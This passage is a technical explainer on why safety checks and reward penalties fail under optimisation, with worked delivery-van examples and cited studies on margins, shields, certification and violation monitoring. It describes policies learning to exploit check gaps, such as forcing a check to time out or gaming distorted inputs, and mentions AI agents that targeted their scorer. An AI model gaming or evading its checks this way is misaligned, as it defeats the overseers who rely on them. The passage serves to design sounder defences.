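A simplified version of their proof uses designs made of two numbers, u and v, both between 0 and 1, which are feasible if u + v ≤ 1. The approximation ignores u and accepts any design with v ≤ 1. Its error is u, so a margin of 0.9 covers the error for 90% of random designs and tightens the check to v ≤ 0.1. Suppose the optimiser maximises v, so it chooses v = 0.1. If it also minimises u, it chooses u = 0, and the design is feasible. If it maximises u instead, it chooses u = 1, and the sum is 1.1, which is infeasible. Depending on how often each case occurs,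 anywhere from none to all of the chosen designs can be infeasible, even though the margin still covers 90% of random ones.

In the experiments, the margin covered between 88.9% and 94.0% of random designs but hardly reduced violations among the chosen ones.

| Problem | Violations without margin | Violations with margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Plant with minimum flow | 36.6% | 35.2% |
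| Water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

In 6 of the 15 runs, violations were more frequent with the margin than without it.

In a further study of the reactor and the plant, Thind and colleagues compared the chosen designs with random designs equally close to the edge of the accepted set. In almost every run, the margin covered a smaller share of the chosen designs than of the random ones, by 12 to 70 percentage points. In the worst run, it covered only 17% of the chosen designs. A poor approximation near the edge would not alone explain this gap, because it would have given both groups similar errors.

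The researchers then added a term to the objective that drew the optimiser towards a design well within the limit. As they increased its weight, coverage of the chosen designs rose and reached 100% in 28 of 30 runs. The approximation and its margin stayed the same throughout, so the difference came from how strongly the optimiser pushed towards the limit.

### Gaps, distorted inputs and missing alternatives

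A check also fails if some actions bypass it. Suppose a program tests every customer the policy adds to a route, but the policy can also swap customers between vans without a test. It can fill a van with eight customers whose mean demand is 10, then exchange them for eight with a mean of 15, which raises the expected load from 80 to 120. A check may also cover only some of the limits. The fuel mask in the satellite study, for example, did not test the distance to the target.

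A gap in the check is more dangerous when the policy can learn to predict it. If the check fails to run on a random 0.1% of decisions, unsafe actions can get through on at most 0.1% of decisions, even if the policy always proposes them. Suppose instead that the check runs out of time whenever more than 60 customers are waiting, and the program then executes the proposal untested. If infeasible nine-customer routes save distance, training can reward the policy for leaving customers waiting until there are enough to make the check time out. Model Predictive Shielding avoids this gap by executing the fallback controller's command whenever the computation runs out of time.

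The policy can also influence the information the check uses. Suppose a car's sensor overestimates the distance to a wall by 5 m when the car approaches at an angle. The car drives at 20 m/s and needs 40 m to stop, but the check lets it hold its speed until it is actually 35 m away. Even with full braking, it then hits the wall at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 35) = 7.1 m/s. Braking later saves time, so a policy rewarded for speed may learn to approach at an angle if its training includes the sensor error but no penalty for the crash.

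For the van, the distorted input could be the reported load. If drivers record what they delivered before running out of stock, rather than what customers ordered, no recorded load exceeds 100. A check that counts overflows in these records finds none, however full the policy makes the vans.

Brorholt and colleagues found a related effect in an experiment with their adaptive shields. These shields learn their probabilities from the states the policy visits, and the policy visits profitable states more often. Suppose a profitable route has a true risk of 12% and 10,000 observations, while a safer route has a true risk of 5% and only 100 observations. Adding margins of 1.4 and 14 percentage points for uncertainty gives cautious estimates of 13.4% and 19%, so the riskier route looks safer. In their aircraft environment, the policy earned slightly more with the learned shield than with one computed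 from the true probabilities, because it took slightly more risk. The researchers attribute this to the policy visiting profitable states more often.

A policy can defeat a check without representing it or trying to deceive it, because training only has to make actions more probable when they lead to more reward. More capable systems may also deliberately target their evaluation. In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on AI agents that directed their efforts at their scorer.

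The last premise fails when the system reaches a state with no safe action. Many programs then relax the rule, for example by allowing the least risky actions or, in the routing method LMask, by allowing late routes after too much backtracking. This is reasonable if such states are rare accidents. But if the relaxed rule allows actions with higher reward than the normal rule does, training can lead the policy into these states more often. A designer can prevent this by making the check reject any action that leads out of the recoverable set, or by ensuring that acting under the relaxed rule never yields more reward than normal operation.

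### Defences against a wrong model

A designer who suspects that demands are correlated can include the correlation in the check. At 0.3, the eight-customer route requires 80 + 1.645 × 14.9 = 104.6 units and fails, so the limit becomes seven customers. If the designer does not know the correlation, the check can assume the worst case of perfect correlation. The standard deviation of n customers is then 3n, and the condition becomes

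10n + 1.645 × 3n ≤ 100

which allows six customers. For a company with 240 customers, this means 40 routes instead of 30, while a correlation of 0.3 would require 35. The calculation assumes that demands are jointly normal, so it protects against an unknown correlation but not against every kind of dependence.

Margins that hold for any distribution can also reduce reward. In tests with a risk budget of 2%, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* ended with a violation probability below the budget in 82 of 90 training runs, but its reward was lower. Part of the loss came from Cantelli's inequality. In one environment, many policies also stayed further from the limit than the inequality required.

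Enlarging a margin without changing its shape is often an inefficient remedy. Thind and colleagues tried a margin that covered 99% of random designs instead of 90%. When the approximation was a symbolic formula, the larger margin protected the chosen designs but made their objective values 20% to 26% worse. When it was a neural network, coverage of the chosen designs still fell 3 to 23 percentage points short of the target.

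Making the margin larger where the optimiser had exposed errors worked better than adding a constant margin. The researchers fitted a correction mainly to the errors at designs that the optimiser had chosen earlier, and compared it with other margins that gave up the same amount of objective value, at three levels. At the highest level, the correction left violations in 7% of reactor problems, 8% of plant problems and 10% of water-network problems, compared with 26%, 20% and 22% for a constant extra margin. On the water network, where the approximation was already accurate, an existing method that averages several approximations did slightly better, leaving violations in 7% of problems.

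Another approach is to keep the optimiser close to the data used to fit the check, but this can also be expensive. For the reactor and the plant, a rule that confined designs to the region spanned by the training data cost between 1.03 and 4.77 times the highest cost level in the comparison, even at its cheapest setting.

### Margins for the number of candidates

Sampling error is easier to control, because a designer can calculate how large it is likely to be. Suppose a program may choose among K candidates and tests them on N sampled days. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true risk of every candidate exceeds its estimate by no more than

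√( ln(K/δ) / (2N) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 candidates, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, this is √(ln 2000 / 20,000), or about 2 percentage points. To enforce a 5% limit, the check should therefore accept a route only if it overflows on at most 3% of the sampled days. The margin depends far more on the number of samples than on the number of candidates:

| Samples | 1 candidate | 100 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
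| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 6.2 points | 9.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 1.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |

With 1,000 samples and 100 candidates, the margin is larger than the 5% limit, so no route can pass. With 10,000 samples, the eight-customer route, which has a 0.9% risk, passes easily, but a route with a true risk of 4% is almost always rejected even though it meets the limit. In Kim and Jang's example, with 349 trial participants and 17 candidate plans, their version of the margin is about 10 percentage points, so a nominal limit of 20% guarantees only that the true risk is at most about 30%.

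The stricter test that allows no overflow in 149 samples also covers 100 candidates, but it would reject the eight-customer route about three times out of four.

Training a neural network can produce an enormous number of different policies, so K is hard to choose. For the van, the designer can count decisions instead. There are about 537 million ways to choose eight of 50 customers. With 10,000 samples, a margin of 3.4 percentage points covers all of them, however the policy selects among them. For continuous commands, the designer would need another measure of how varied the possible decisions are. Liu and colleagues point out that such a measure can be hard to estimate and that the resulting margin may be larger than necessary. They propose using the worst case over distributions near the observed one, and prove that their version is close to the least cautious method that gives the required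 protection for all decisions at once.

None of these margins corrects a wrong simulator. If the simulator draws demands independently, it will estimate an overflow risk of about 0.9% for a cluster of neighbours whose true risk is 9.0%, whether it uses 10,000 samples or 10 million.

### Fresh data and a record of violations

A designer can let the program choose and then test the result on new data, instead of allowing for every candidate in advance. A route with an 8% risk that passed the first test by luck would have well under a 0.1% chance of passing a second test on 1,000 new days. The new data must play no part in the choice. If the designer keeps retraining the policy until it passes the same test, the test days become training data, and the result is again subject to the optimizer's curse.

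Thind and colleagues turn this idea into a certificate for a whole decision process:

1. Use one set of problems to choose the margin, then fix it.
2. Solve 300 new problems with that margin.
3. Check each chosen design with the slow simulator.
4. Certify the margin if at most 19 of the 300 designs break the limit.

The target is a violation rate of at most 12%. The threshold is much stricter, at 19 violations (6.3%), because the study tested 40 margins and had to keep the probability of falsely certifying any of them below 5%. The researchers then tested 30 of the margins on another 200 problems each. The 22 certified margins had violation rates of at most 5%, while the eight rejected margins had rates between 13% and 20%.

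At one cost level, the procedure took 1,800 runs of the slow simulator, 1,500 to choose the margin and 300 to certify it. The strict threshold also rejects some acceptable margins. A margin with a true violation rate of 10%, which is within the target, would be certified only about 2% of the time. The certificate applies to the whole process, including the optimiser and the mix of problems, so a different optimiser requires a new certificate. By the same reasoning, a policy needs a new test after each round of training.

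Giving more weight to the random designs that resemble the optimiser's choices, a standard correction for differences between test data and actual use, does not help here. When the limit is binding, those choices lie exactly on the edge of the accepted set, where random designs almost never fall, so there are none to give more weight to.

Holding back data for a final test also leaves less for making the decision. Cross-validation reduces this loss by splitting the data in several ways, but it requires solving the problem again for each split. Iyengar and colleagues derive a formula that estimates the optimistic bias and requires solving the problem only once. The formula corrects the estimated objective, such as the cost of a plan, but does not certify that the plan meets an uncertain limit.

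After deployment, the designer can compare the actual number of violations with the number the check predicted. Suppose the van company expects overflows on 0.9% of its routes and raises an alarm if at least 5 of 100 routes overflow. If the prediction is right, the alarm goes off by chance about 0.2% of the time. If the policy sends out only clusters with a true risk of 9.0%, it goes off 95% of the time. The comparison works even if nobody has thought of the correlation, because it depends only on the outcomes.

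However, violations have to occur before anyone can count them. Around nine of the 100 routes will have overflowed, which a delivery company may accept but a spacecraft operator may not. The comparison also has to continue for as long as the policy changes, because an early comparison would probably find nothing wrong. When clusters make up only 10% of routes, the overflow rate is 1.7% and the alarm goes off in about 3% of cases.

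### How training exploits a penalty

Unlike a feasibility check, a reward penalty has no set of accepted solutions that could contain gaps, but training can exploit errors in the simulator or in the signal that records violations. For example, if the simulator leaves out correlations between neighbouring customers' demands, routes that cluster neighbours incur the same penalty as other routes and are shorter, so training favours them. Increasing the penalty does not help, because both kinds of route have the same overflow risk in the simulator.

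A simulator with too few scenarios causes the same problem as a check with too few samples. If the policy trains on the same 100 recorded days, a route with an 8% overflow risk has an 18% chance of overflowing on five or fewer of them. Its penalty is then too low, and a policy that compares many routes on those days will tend to pick the ones that had few overflows by chance. Drawing new days for each round of training reduces this error but does not correct any error in the simulator's distribution.

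Errors in the violation signal can be just as harmful. At λ = 100 km, adding a ninth customer raises the expected penalty by 12.4 km. Suppose the company records every overflow in the city but only 30% of those in rural areas. A ninth rural customer then raises the expected penalty by 3.7 km, so a policy trained on these records will add one whenever this saves more than 3.7 km. If the company records an overflow only when the van returns for more stock, a policy that can skip customers can avoid the penalty by leaving the last ones unserved.

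A penalty can also fail when the simulator and the signal are both correct. Brorholt and colleagues gave their unshielded policies a strong penalty for violations, but in the gravity-well environment, 99.2% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. They explain that frequent positive rewards outweighed the penalty. The policy was not exploiting an error, because it could earn more total reward by incurring the penalty than by avoiding violations.

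Combining a check with a penalty helps most when the two rely on different information. A penalty based on delivery records could discourage clusters of neighbours that the check accepts, provided the records include enough market days and drivers report every overflow.
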